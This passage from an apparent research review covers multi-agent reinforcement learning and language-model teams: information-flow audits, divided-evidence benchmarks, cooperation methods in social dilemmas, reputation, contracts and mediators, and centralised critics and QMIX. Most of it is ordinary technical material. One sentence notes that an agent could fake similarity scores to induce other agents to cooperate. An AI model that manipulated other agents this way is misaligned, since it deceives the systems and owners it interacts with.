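Overcooked provides a test of the measure of private information flow. Both cooks see the whole kitchen in the original version, while OvercookedV2 hides some information from teammates. The measure detected a dependence in one of the five original layouts (20%) and nine of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts (82%), which the researchers treat as a validation. Both samples are small, and six of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts are new designs, so hidden information is not the only difference between the two groups.

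This measure also has a mathematical problem, because the exact value of private information flow is zero for every policy under decentralised execution. Agent $j$ chooses its action using only its own history and current observation, plus perhaps some private randomness. Once we know that history and observation, nothing agent $i$ knows can improve our prediction of $j$'s action. The positive values in the audit must therefore come from approximation. The audit represents histories by a network's internal state or a short window of past steps, and estimates the information from a limited number of samples. If the representation misses some of what agent $j$ knows, agent $i$'s information can help predict $j$'s action. The result for 26 of 37 scenarios may still be a rough sign that teammates' information is related to one another's actions, but it doesn't show that the agents needed that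 information.

A memoryless policy can't use its history, so its true history–action relevance is zero, and any higher estimate is an error. On the SMAX version of 3s5z, the audit's estimate was 0.07 for memoryless IPPO policies, higher than the 0.05 for MAPPO policies with memory. The shuffling test doesn't fully correct for this error. Past observations resemble the current one, so they can seem to predict an action that depends only on the current observation. Shuffling the actions also breaks the link between the action and the current observation, so the shuffled data no longer contain the source of the error. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators are biased in finite samples and advise caution with borderline cases.

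The measures also capture dependence, not causation. A blind robot might follow the same memorised route every day. Its surroundings and action at each step would be the same from day to day, so an observer could predict one from the other. Observation–action relevance would be high even though the robot sees nothing. To find out whether agents use their observations, an experimenter has to alter those observations. The audit does this in two MPE tasks by adding noise to what agents see. As expected, performance fell more in the task with the higher observation–action relevance, but two tasks are too few to establish a general relationship.

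These results describe only the policies that IPPO and MAPPO learned. A stronger algorithm might learn to use memory or exploit a shortcut where these two did not.

The measures are more informative when the algorithm stays the same and only the flow of information changes. The audit compares three MPE tasks in this way, using MAPPO with memory. In the first, each agent sees the other's goal and has a wide communication channel. History accounted for only about 6% of the remaining uncertainty about actions there. In the second, a speaker that can't move sees the goal and has to direct a listener through a narrow channel. This task had the highest directed action information, above 0.15. History mattered most in the third, where agents have to spread out over different landmarks without communicating. Memory improved returns in all three tasks, but by far the most for the speaker and listener.

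### Why memory helped on every StarCraft-style map

Memory helped on all 12 SMAX maps, including versions of 2s3z and 3s5z, where open-loop policies had done as well as closed-loop ones in 2023. The two findings are compatible because the 2023 experiment removed observations but kept the time step, while the audit removed memory and kept the current observation.

An agent that plays a fixed sequence of actions has to know which step it has reached. A network with memory can count steps, while one without memory needs a clock or an observation that reveals the time. Memory may therefore have helped agents on the older maps by letting them track time, not by helping them infer anything about hidden enemies.

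The sizes of the gains fit this explanation. Memory raised the return by 1.24 on 2s3z and 1.17 on 3s5z, the two largest gains on any SMAX map. On the three maps in the audit where open-loop policies had failed in 2023, the gains were between 0.17 and 0.36. This evidence is only suggestive, because those three maps are hard, which may leave less room for any policy to gain, and SMAX is not identical to the original game. A direct test would be to give the memoryless policies the time step and measure the gap again.

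Agents' use of memory as a clock can't fully explain its benefit on the SMACv2-style maps, because random starts prevent fixed action sequences from working. Memory probably has other uses there, such as keeping track of enemies that have moved out of sight.

### Language-model teams with divided evidence

Language-model agents that have not trained together in an environment can't rely on conventions learned there over millions of steps. But experimenters can still divide the evidence among these agents in a way that lets an agent complete the task without the parts given to the others.

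*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), released in October, contains 600 task instances of three kinds. In the reasoning task, two agents answer a question from separate pieces of evidence. In the scheduling task, five agents with private calendars look for a 20-minute slot that suits everyone. In the game, four to eight agents collect resources on a grid and carry them to warehouses, seeing only nearby cells.

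The benchmark tests different ways of organising the team. A memory stores what the agents have learned, a protocol prescribes the form of their messages and the stages of the discussion, and routing decides who writes to whom. The basic set-up has none of these, and in the game it allows no messages at all. Chu and colleagues tested five models on reasoning and four on the other tasks, with these average scores out of 100:

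| Task | What the score measures | Basic set-up | Full set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Word overlap with the correct answer | 26–56 | 33–59 |
| Scheduling | Share of meetings that suit everyone | 1–23 | 42–64 |
| Game | Resources delivered, relative to a planner that sees the whole map | 19–43 | 30–62 |

In scheduling, much of the difficulty was keeping track of the negotiation. Keeping a record of earlier rounds raised the success rate of agents using the model Qwen-Plus from 13.5% to 39.5%. Also giving each agent a list of its free times added only half a percentage point, while a protocol for proposing and voting brought the success rate to 63.5%.

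Agents in this game can earn most of their score without sharing what they see. Qwen-Plus teams with a memory but no messages scored 53, and adding messages with the best routing and protocol raised this to 62. For the other three models, messages added 5 to 10 points. A team could therefore do fairly well while communicating badly.

Agents can fail the reasoning task in a different way. One question asked which of two fictional authors had won more awards. The first agent's evidence listed three awards for one author and none for the other. The agent took this to mean that the second author had won none, and answered before its partner could report that author's four. Under the protocol, which forbids a final answer in the first message, the agent asked its partner and got the answer right.

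Chu and colleagues checked that the supporting facts were enough to answer each question and that the rest of the text was not. These checks don't show that both agents' shares are necessary. Giving a single agent each share on its own would test this, just as blind policies test whether observations are necessary.

MASBench's main experiments vary how the team works but keep the evidence divided, so they don't measure how much harm the division does. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) addresses this question with 180 tasks and seven models. In some tasks, two agents plan a menu, each knowing only part of the ingredient stock and of the guests' preferences. In others, a leader and two workers divide up ten jobs. Each agent knows its own resources and part of a shared budget, and the leader makes the final decision. A plan's score is its reward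 as a percentage of the best possible reward, or zero if the plan uses more than is available.

The researchers compared these teams with a single agent that had all the information and decided alone. When the menu task gave preferences as numbers, the strongest model, GPT-5.1, did almost as well as a team (95.6) as it did alone (96.7). When the agents had to work from incomplete written descriptions of the guests, the team scored 56 and the single agent 91. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored only 12 as a team even with numerical preferences, compared with 95 alone.

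On the job-allocation task, some models did better as a team with divided information than as a single agent with all of it. This comparison changes two things, since the single agent has more information but nobody to discuss its plan with. Wang and colleagues therefore added teams in which every agent had all the information. Without external calculation tools, the scores were:

| Model | Team, divided information | Single agent, full information | Team, full information |
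|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

The difference between the two kinds of team measures how much dividing the information hurts performance, and the difference between the last two columns measures how much discussion helps. For GLM-4.7, dividing the information lowered performance by about 19 points and discussion raised it by 21. Comparing only the divided team with the single agent would have suggested that division did no harm. In the cases that Wang and colleagues inspected, discussion helped because agents caught one another's mistakes, such as a plan that gave one worker more jobs than it had time for.

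A low score can also come from poor arithmetic. When agents had access to a program that solves the allocation problem from their own estimates, the score of DeepSeek-V3.2's divided team rose from 53.5 to 80.6. The score of GPT-5.1's team fell slightly, from 80.3 to 76.1, and its final plan never exactly matched the program's proposal.

All seven models ran in one fixed agent design with their internal reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, and dividing information may reduce their performance by a quite different amount.

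## What agents can see of one another

In a common-payoff task, an agent knows what its partners earn because everyone earns the same, but in a social dilemma it may not. It may also not know what the others did, how they choose their actions, how they learn, or whether it has met them before. Algorithms meant to produce cooperation in social dilemmas differ widely in how much of this information they require.

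| Information about co-players | A method that assumes it | Would deployment supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Past actions | Tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last action | Often, but with gaps and errors |
| Rewards | Inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for earning more or less than others | Rarely, unless one operator runs all the agents |
| Policy parameters | LOLA, which calculates how a co-player's policy is about to change | Rarely, although some co-players may run published models |
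| Learning rule | LOLA, which assumes that the co-player learns in one particular way | Rarely, and the rule may change without notice |
| Identity | Reputation systems, which attach a record to each agent | Only if agents can't easily change their names |

The answers in the last column depend mostly on who owns the agents. A company that runs every robot in a warehouse can give each robot access to the others' rewards and parameters. AI assistants that work for different users can see at most each other's messages and some results of each other's actions. Even if an assistant runs on a published model, its instructions and memory usually stay private.

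### Past actions, seen with errors

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard test of cooperation between two selfish players. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action, so that action is all it needs to observe. Two tit-for-tat players who see each other's actions correctly each earn 3 every round.

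Now suppose that each player sometimes misreads the other's last action. Player A wrongly thinks B defected, and defects in return. In the next round B copies that defection, while A, who saw B cooperate, cooperates again. The two then take turns defecting and earn an average of 2.5 each per round. The next misreading is equally likely to return them to mutual cooperation or to lead them into mutual defection, where each earns 1 per round until another error makes them alternate again.

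In the long run, all four combinations of actions are equally common, so each player averages

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) = 2.25 .$$

This average is the same for any error rate $\varepsilon$ above zero, as long as both players make errors equally often and independently. The error rate only affects how quickly they approach it. After $t$ rounds in which errors could have occurred, the expected payoff per round is

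$$2.25 + \lambda^t - \tfrac{1}{4}\lambda^{2t}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - 2\varepsilon .$$

With an error rate of 1%, the players are still earning 2.90 per round after ten rounds, but only 2.58 after 50 and 2.38 after 100. An experimenter who adds a little noise but keeps the matches short could therefore conclude that tit-for-tat copes well with errors.

Generous tit-for-tat repairs most of this damage. It always answers cooperation with cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with some probability $g$. A player who forgives too often can be exploited, so $g$ has an upper limit. Defecting once against a cooperator gains 2 extra points now, but the other player retaliates with probability $1-g$, in which case the defector loses 3 points in the next round. If later rounds count as much as the present one, defecting brings no net gain as long as $3(1-g) \ge 2$, so $g$ can be at most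 1/3. With $g = 1/3$ and an error rate of 1%, two generous players average about 2.98 points per round, compared with 2.25 for two strict ones. Against a player who always defects, the generous player does worse, earning only 2/3 of a point per round while the strict one earns 1.

Wu and Axelrod (1995) found generous tit-for-tat highly effective when the players it meets have not adapted to noise. They also studied contrition, in which a player who has defected by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation without defecting in return. Contrition requires a player to know that the mistake was its own, which is realistic when the error is in carrying out an action, such as a message that fails to send. If the other player instead misread an action that was carried out correctly, neither player knows which of them should be contrite.

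These results matter because tit-for-tat owes much of its fame to tournaments without noise. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for this game, and tit-for-tat won both of the resulting tournaments. Axelrod drew general advice from its success, including never to defect first, to answer defection promptly, to forgive, and not to be too clever. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the surviving code of all 63 entries again, 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in 63% of the reruns. When the researchers flipped 1% of all actions at random, it dropped out of the top ten, and the average rate of cooperation across the tournament fell from 75% to 65%. (For two tit-for-tat players, it makes no difference whether the errors affect actions or the perception of them, because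 each player reacts only to the other's last action.)

Knight and colleagues point out that the noisy rerun is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have made their strategies more forgiving if Axelrod had announced noise in the rules. But tit-for-tat's lead was fragile without noise too. When Knight and colleagues added strategies from a later tournament to the noiseless version, two generous variants of tit-for-tat came first and third, and tit-for-tat came fourth, though the differences were tiny, with scores of 2.83, 2.82 and 2.81.

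In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments between random groups drawn from 195 strategies, varying the match length and noise level. No strategy did well everywhere. They keep Axelrod's rule against defecting first, but only for games that are long or free of noise, and they recommend generosity when there is noise. They also reverse two of his points, since the best strategies were slightly envious and often quite complicated. Axelrod's conclusions were correct for his own tournaments, where players saw every action exactly and most opponents were willing to cooperate.

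Deployed agents will often be in the noisy version of the game. An assistant that uses a shared online service can't see how many requests the others send. It notices that the service has slowed down, which could mean that others are sending too many requests or that a server has failed. If it retaliates by sending more requests, it may start a conflict over a technical fault.

### Other agents' rewards

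Another family of methods gives each agent a social preference, an extra term in its objective that depends on how well the others are doing. Inequity aversion is a well-known example that reinforcement-learning researchers took over from economics. Let $r_i$ be agent $i$'s current reward and $e_i$ a running total of its recent rewards, in which older rewards count for less. In a group of $N$ agents, agent $i$ tries to maximise the long-run total of

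$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j - e_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i - e_j,\, 0).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the agent's penalty for being behind the others, and $\beta$ sets its penalty for being ahead. Suppose one of three agents has a running total of 6, while the others have 2 and 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, its penalty is $(0.1/2) \times (4 + 6) = 0.5$, so an apple worth 1 point gives it a net reward of only 0.5. To calculate this penalty, the agent needs the other two totals, which come from the other agents' rewards.

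Researchers often test preferences for altruism and fairness in Clean Up, a game in which agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Waste builds up in a river, and apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does better by eating while the others clean. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window of the map but learned using every other agent's reward. A test can therefore be partially observable in the usual sense and still give agents information that no sensor would provide.

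Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (October 2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, asked whether agents can learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. Each agent first learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did, and what it observed next. It then applies this predictor to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. This estimate replaces the other agent's true reward in the social preference. In some variants, the agent also judges the other agent's position using its own value estimate, which forecasts future reward.

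The researchers tried two ways of using the estimates. One adds the social preference to the reward the agent learns from. The other leaves the reward alone and changes the policy update, so that an action gets more credit if the others then do better than expected. They combined these methods with several preferences, including inequity aversion and simple benevolence, under which an agent gains whenever the others' average outcome improves.

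The researchers used three games. Escape Room and Clean Up each had five agents. In Escape Room, at least three agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before anyone at the door can collect 10 points. In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that grow back only near other apples, so stripping a patch bare destroys it for good. They tuned each method on three random seeds, then fixed its settings and trained it from scratch on eight held-out seeds.

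Plain PPO agents in Escape Room never learned to pull the lever. The best agents using estimated rewards reached the optimum of 17 points per episode, as did agents with access to true rewards. In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents that used the estimates in the policy update collected twice as many apples as plain PPO agents. Agents with true rewards collected even more, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent. The estimates were weakest in this game, partly because agents can fire a beam that takes 50 points from its target, and this penalty dominated what the reward predictors learned.

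The most productive group in Clean Up consisted of benevolent agents with true rewards. It gathered 1,530 apples per episode, but its poorest agent got none. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. The best group with estimated rewards used inequity aversion and the look-ahead. It gathered about 12% fewer apples, but each agent ate about a fifth of them and did about a fifth of the cleaning, so which group did better depends on how welfare is measured.

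The two groups also had different preferences, and only one used the look-ahead, so this fairness should not be credited to hiding the rewards. When benevolent agents added estimates of others' rewards to their own, they split into eaters and cleaners, as agents with true rewards did. Mohamed and colleagues think the look-ahead made the difference for inequity aversion. Judged by past rewards alone, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Agents with true rewards, no look-ahead and a strong dislike of being ahead stopped eating altogether.

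The same look-ahead failed when agents saw only a 15-by-15 window. An agent in the orchard, surrounded by apples, judges the prospects of an agent at the river from the river agent's window, which may show no apples. The orchard agent therefore estimates a large gap between them that doesn't exist, and if it dislikes being ahead, it changes its behaviour to close that gap. Cooperation collapsed in this variant, which had shared the apples evenly under the full view. The reward estimates were as accurate as before, so they did not cause the collapse. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation, and adding it to agents with true rewards destroyed their cooperation.

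Benevolent agents that used the estimates in the policy update still cooperated when they had the smaller window. They gathered as many apples in Clean Up as under the full view, and several times as many as plain PPO in Commons Harvest. For these agents, a mistaken value estimate makes the credit for individual actions noisier, but it doesn't give them a lasting reason to avoid a gap that doesn't exist. An evaluator who had tested only with the full map would have picked the wrong variant for a setting with limited views.

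During training, each of these agents still receives every other agent's observations and actions, including views of parts of the map that it can't see itself. Only rewards, parameters and value estimates stay private. Cars from different manufacturers might see one another's movements, but they would be unlikely to share camera recordings. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

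The method also works best when all agents value the same things. In one experiment, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, so the others could no longer infer their true rewards. Groups that estimated each other's rewards still divided their points more evenly than groups that saw the true rewards. But the agents that valued apples more did not get a different share of them in either kind of group.

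### Policy parameters and learning rules

A selfish agent that knows how its co-player learns can try to steer that learning. Researchers call this opponent shaping. The best-known early method is LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, as if the other agent's policy would stay as it is. A LOLA agent adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise

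$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big),$$

which is its return after the co-player has taken one learning step of size $\eta$. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this can favour reciprocity. If the first agent answers cooperation with cooperation, the second agent's next learning step will tend to make it cooperate more, which benefits the first.

In its basic form, this calculation requires the co-player's parameters, expected return, learning rule and learning step size. Strangers' agents would not normally reveal any of these. A further problem arises when two agents that use this calculation meet, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*).

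Later methods avoid calculating the co-player's learning step. They treat a long series of the co-player's updates as a single extended task, in which the shaping agent learns by trial and error how its behaviour affects what the co-player later learns. The shaping agent does not need the co-player's parameters, but the researcher has to make one agent a naive learner that updates often and the other a shaper that updates slowly. Nobody could enforce this division in an open system.

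In February 2026, Weis and colleagues removed this division as well. Their agents used sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a match and can adapt to an opponent during it without changing their parameters. Each agent played half of its training matches against another learning agent and half against simple opponents. Each simple opponent was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Matches lasted 100 rounds, and the agents were not told whom they were facing.

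Further experiments showed how these agents learned to cooperate with one another. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to work out during a match how its opponent played and to respond in the way that earned it the most reward. This made it vulnerable to extortion, in which an opponent rewards cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile and keeps the larger share. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of the first learned to extort it. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate, and as a result both cooperated more.

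Cooperation depended on the agents not knowing whom they faced. In one variation, the researchers told each agent at the start of a match whether its opponent was another learner and, if it was a simple opponent instead, gave the agent the five numbers. These agents ended up defecting against each other. They no longer had to work out who the opponent was, so they never developed the adaptive behaviour that makes extortion possible. Agents that trained only against other learners also ended up defecting.

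For teams with a common payoff, Oliehoek and colleagues proved that better information can't lower the value of the best joint policy. This guarantee doesn't extend to self-interested learners, and here an identity label alone turned cooperation into defection. An experimenter who gives agents extra information to make a test easier may therefore make cooperation harder.

The in-context method still assumes that players see each other's past actions without error, and its results come from one game with two players. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (October 2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, make a different trade. Their agent doesn't see its co-player's rewards, but it sees the entire state of the game and every action the co-player takes. It learns a function $Q_i(s, x, y)$, which estimates its own future reward if it plays $x$ and the co-player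 plays $y$ in state $s$. It also learns to predict the co-player's response $\hat{y}$ to each of its own actions. To rate a pair of actions, it then adds a second term in which the two players swap places:

$$Q_i(s, x, y) + \alpha\, Q_i(s, \hat{y}, x).$$

The second term estimates how good the outcome would be for the agent if it were in the co-player's position. If the game lasts one round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, $\alpha = 1$ and the prediction is correct, cooperating is worth $3 + 3 = 6$ against a cooperator and $0 + 5 = 5$ against a defector. Defecting is worth $5 + 0 = 5$ and $1 + 1 = 2$ respectively. The agent therefore cooperates whatever the other does, which makes it easy to exploit. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 4, the agent earned 0.7 per round against an ordinary PPO learner, which earned 3.7.

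To prevent this, the full method also learns a hostile policy by subtracting the second term. The agent tracks how far the co-player's actions fall short of what a cooperative player would do. When the accumulated shortfall passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again. With this addition, the agent and a PPO learner together earned 5.99 per round out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO learners. The results were less clear on a small two-player version of Clean Up. Two PPO agents earned 14 in total, a PPO agent paired with the switching agent earned 16, and one paired with the always-cooperative agent earned 18. There were only five runs and the ranges overlap, so the order could easily be due to chance.

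The restriction to two players matters for this method because an agent with only one co-player knows whom to punish when its prospects drop. In a larger group, it would first have to find out who was responsible. The full view of the state also matters, because an agent that sees only part of the map can't tell whether a co-player is shirking or cleaning out of sight. Morri and colleagues say their agent needs no access to the co-player's policy, but their training formula averages over the co-player's actual action probabilities. An agent without access to these would have to use its own predictions instead.

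### What reputation, contracts and mediators must observe

The designer of a platform can change the rules under which agents meet instead of changing how they learn. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rules using the same six language models and the same four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game in which one player decides how much to entrust to another, and a game in which two sellers undercut each other's prices. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in all possible combinations, except under the reputation rule, where partners changed every round. In the scores below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

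| Rule | What it requires someone to observe | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | Nothing | 0.07 |
| Repetition with the same partners | Players see one another's past actions | 0.59 |
| Reputation, short record | Players see what a new partner did in earlier games with others | 0.32 |
| Reputation, extended record | Players also see how those others had behaved, and their partners before them | 0.23 |
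| Mediator | The mediator sees which players have handed their decision over to it | 0.70 |
| Contract | Whoever enforces the contract sees the players' actions and can transfer payoffs | 0.80 |

Game theory would not predict such large differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the extended form of reputation, mediators and contracts can all sustain full cooperation among rational players, if repeated games are likely enough to continue. The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but universal defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem also assumes that every player sees exactly what everyone has done so far in the game, and tit-for-tat failed when that assumption did not hold.

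In theory, the extended record should help, because it lets a player distinguish a partner who defected to exploit someone from one who defected to punish an exploiter. But the language models did worse with it than with the short record. They also cooperated more when the record covered fewer past rounds. Under reputation, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that histories are hard for the models to interpret, whereas a contract states how it changes the payoffs. This explanation fits the models' written reasoning, in which they expressed doubts about the other players' intentions far more often under reputation than under any other rule.

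However, the scores don't isolate the effect of information. Under mediators and contracts, the models proposed designs and then voted on them, so one good proposal could help everyone. The reputation systems gave players raw histories without any agreed standard for judging them. Tewolde warns that other versions of the same rules could rank differently. The mix of models also affected the results. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, and the small Qwen model often failed to use the winning mediator, which explains much of why mediators scored lower than contracts. When the researchers simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned most, the scores for repetition, mediators and contracts all rose to 0.99 or above, while the one-off game's fell to 0.02. They could not run this simulation for reputation.

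A contract needs accurate monitoring, but it can tolerate errors better than tit-for-tat does. Suppose two players with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 agree that a defector pays the other player a fine $F$, and that the monitor misreads each action with probability $\varepsilon$. A defector pays the fine with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, and a cooperator pays it by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. Defecting brings at most 2 extra points, so cooperating is better as long as

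$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)F > 2 .$$

A fine of 2.5 keeps both players cooperating as long as the monitor misreads fewer than 10% of actions, and a fine of 4 does so up to 25%. Mistaken fines only move points from one player to the other, so the players still average 3 points per round. This requires something that both players value and can transfer, and someone with the power to collect it.

A mediator needs to observe much less, only which players have handed over their decisions to it. It announces in advance what it will do in every case. For example, it might cooperate on behalf of both players if both hand over their decisions, and defect on behalf of one if the other refuses. However, players have to give up control of their actions, which many owners would not allow.

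Reputation depends on identity, since a bad record is harmless to an agent that can return under a new name. Some methods would instead use identity to let agents cooperate with others that make decisions the same way. Tewolde reports experiments in which the platform gave language models a score for how similar they were to their co-player. Cooperation generally rose with the score, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful comparison or was random. A platform that published such scores, or an agent that faked them, could therefore get agents with little in common to cooperate.

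## Who controls and trains the agents

Researchers use "decentralised" for at least five features of a multi-agent system: who chooses the actions, what each agent knows while acting, what each agent learns from, whether agents share network parameters, and who owns the agents. A system can be decentralised in one of these respects and centralised in another.

In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues trained StarCraft teams with IPPO, an independent learning algorithm. In *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (2025), Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed designed a method for agents that communicate over a network and have no central computer, even during training.

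| Feature | Central if | StarCraft agents | Networked agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selection | one controller chooses for everyone | Decentralised | Decentralised |
| Information while acting | agents use one another's observations | Decentralised | Neighbours exchange beliefs about the state |
| Learning signal | training uses other agents' data | Own observations, but one team reward | Own rewards, plus neighbours' value estimates |
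| Network parameters | all agents share one network | Central | Decentralised |
| Ownership | one designer builds every agent | Central | Central, since all agents run one algorithm towards one goal |

The StarCraft agents don't need to exchange messages in battle, but a central program has to pool their experience to train the network they share. The networked agents can learn without such a program, but they have to exchange messages both to learn and to act. An operator therefore can't tell from the word "decentralised" whether a method needs agents to be connected to a central program during training or to each other.

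### What a critic does with central information

IPPO and MAPPO are actor-critic methods. The actor is an agent's policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates future reward. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play some episodes, and the training program records their observations, actions and rewards.
2. The critic estimates how much reward the team could expect at each point.
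3. Each actor makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than the critic expected, and less likely if it led to a worse one.
4. The critic moves its estimates closer to the rewards that actually followed.

A local critic receives only its own agent's history, while a central critic receives every agent's history, the true state, or both. The actor is the same in either case. The agents don't need the critic to act, so the operator can discard it after training.

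*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that giving a critic more information does not, in general, make it better for training agents. Suppose that in the two-door task both agents go where their private signals point, and the critic rates each action directly. An exact local critic rates following the signal at 2.8, the average over everything the agent can't see. A central critic that also sees the prize and the partner's action rates the same choice at 10 in 64% of cases and −10 in the other 36%. These ratings also average 2.8, so both critics change the policy in the same direction on average, but the central critic's updates vary far more from one episode to the next.

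A central critic therefore doesn't solve the coordination problem by itself, and five agents stuck following their signals in this task would stay stuck if one were added.

A central critic's estimates can be easier to learn than a local critic's. If the partner starts to wait, the true local value of following the signal falls from 2.8 to −10, and the local critic has to relearn it. The central critic estimates that combination of actions separately, so its estimate stays correct. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the choice as a trade-off between more accurate estimates and steadier policy updates, and concludes that neither kind of critic is likely to be better in every setting.

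Giving the critic only the true state can seriously harm training. In the tiger problem, listening doesn't move the tiger, so a critic that receives only the tiger's position gives the same estimate before and after the agents listen. Listening then seems useless, even though it makes the next decision safer. Lyu and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the policy updates can be arbitrarily large, and recommend a critic that receives the histories as well as the state. On most of the popular benchmarks they tested, the kind of critic made no significant difference. They attribute this partly to how little information is hidden from the agents in those benchmarks, which is consistent with the audit of 37 scenarios.

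### Value factorisation and the actions it can miss

Value factorisation uses central information differently. Each agent $i$ has a network that gives a value $Q_i$ to each of its own actions. During training, a mixing function combines the values of the chosen actions into one estimate for the team, $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The training program compares this estimate with the team's reward plus the estimated value of what follows, and uses the error to adjust the mixing function and every agent's network. After training, the program discards the mixing function, and each agent takes the action with the highest $Q_i$.

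This works only if the agents' separate choices add up to the best joint action according to $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The early method VDN ensures this by making $Q_{\text{tot}}$ the sum of the agents' values. QMIX allows any mixing function that satisfies the monotonicity condition

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i,$$

which means that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. As *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, QMIX enforces the condition by keeping the weights of its mixing network at or above zero.

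The condition rules out some simple tasks. Suppose two robots can lift a heavy shelf together. They receive 5 if both lift, −10 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 lifts** | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 turns** | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Robot 1 should lift if and only if robot 2 does. But QMIX gives robot 1 a single ranking of its actions, and monotonicity means the team's value must follow that ranking whatever robot 2 does. No monotonic function can therefore reproduce the table, so QMIX can only approximate it.

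If both robots rank lifting last, the closest fit is −7 for the five combinations in which anyone lifts and 0 for the rest. Its total squared error is $12^2 + 4 \times 3^2 = 180$. If both rank lifting first, the closest fit is 5 for lifting together and −5 for everything else, with an error of $8 \times 5^2 = 200$. The remaining rankings also have errors above 180. Even with unlimited data, a QMIX team that weighs all nine combinations equally therefore learns never to lift and earns 0 instead of 5.

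*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) traces the failure to this equal weighting and proves that suitable weights recover the best joint action. In the lifting game, halving the weight of every combination except joint lifting is enough, because the errors become 150 for ranking lifting last and 100 for ranking it first. The paper's own example has payoffs of 8 and −12 instead of 5 and −10, and the argument fails with those numbers. The fit it presents as the best has an error of 400, but a monotonic fit that assigns 8 to the best joint action and −6 to everything else has an error of 288 and picks the right action.

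Even so, QMIX can fail in practice where a correct fit exists. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, trained it on a similar game with payoffs of 12, −12 and 0. It estimated the value of the best joint action as −12, and its agents ended up with a payoff of 0. One likely reason is that once agents begin to avoid an action, they rarely try it at the same time. When the researchers removed the monotonicity condition, the agents reached the payoff of 12. They prove for one-step games that if agents mostly take the actions they currently rate highest, learning moves away from solutions in which the agents' separate choices and the best joint action disagree. Their version also outperformed QMIX on hard StarCraft maps, but there it also used a different update rule and an exploration bonus, so the gain may not come from removing the condition alone.

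### Independent against centralised training

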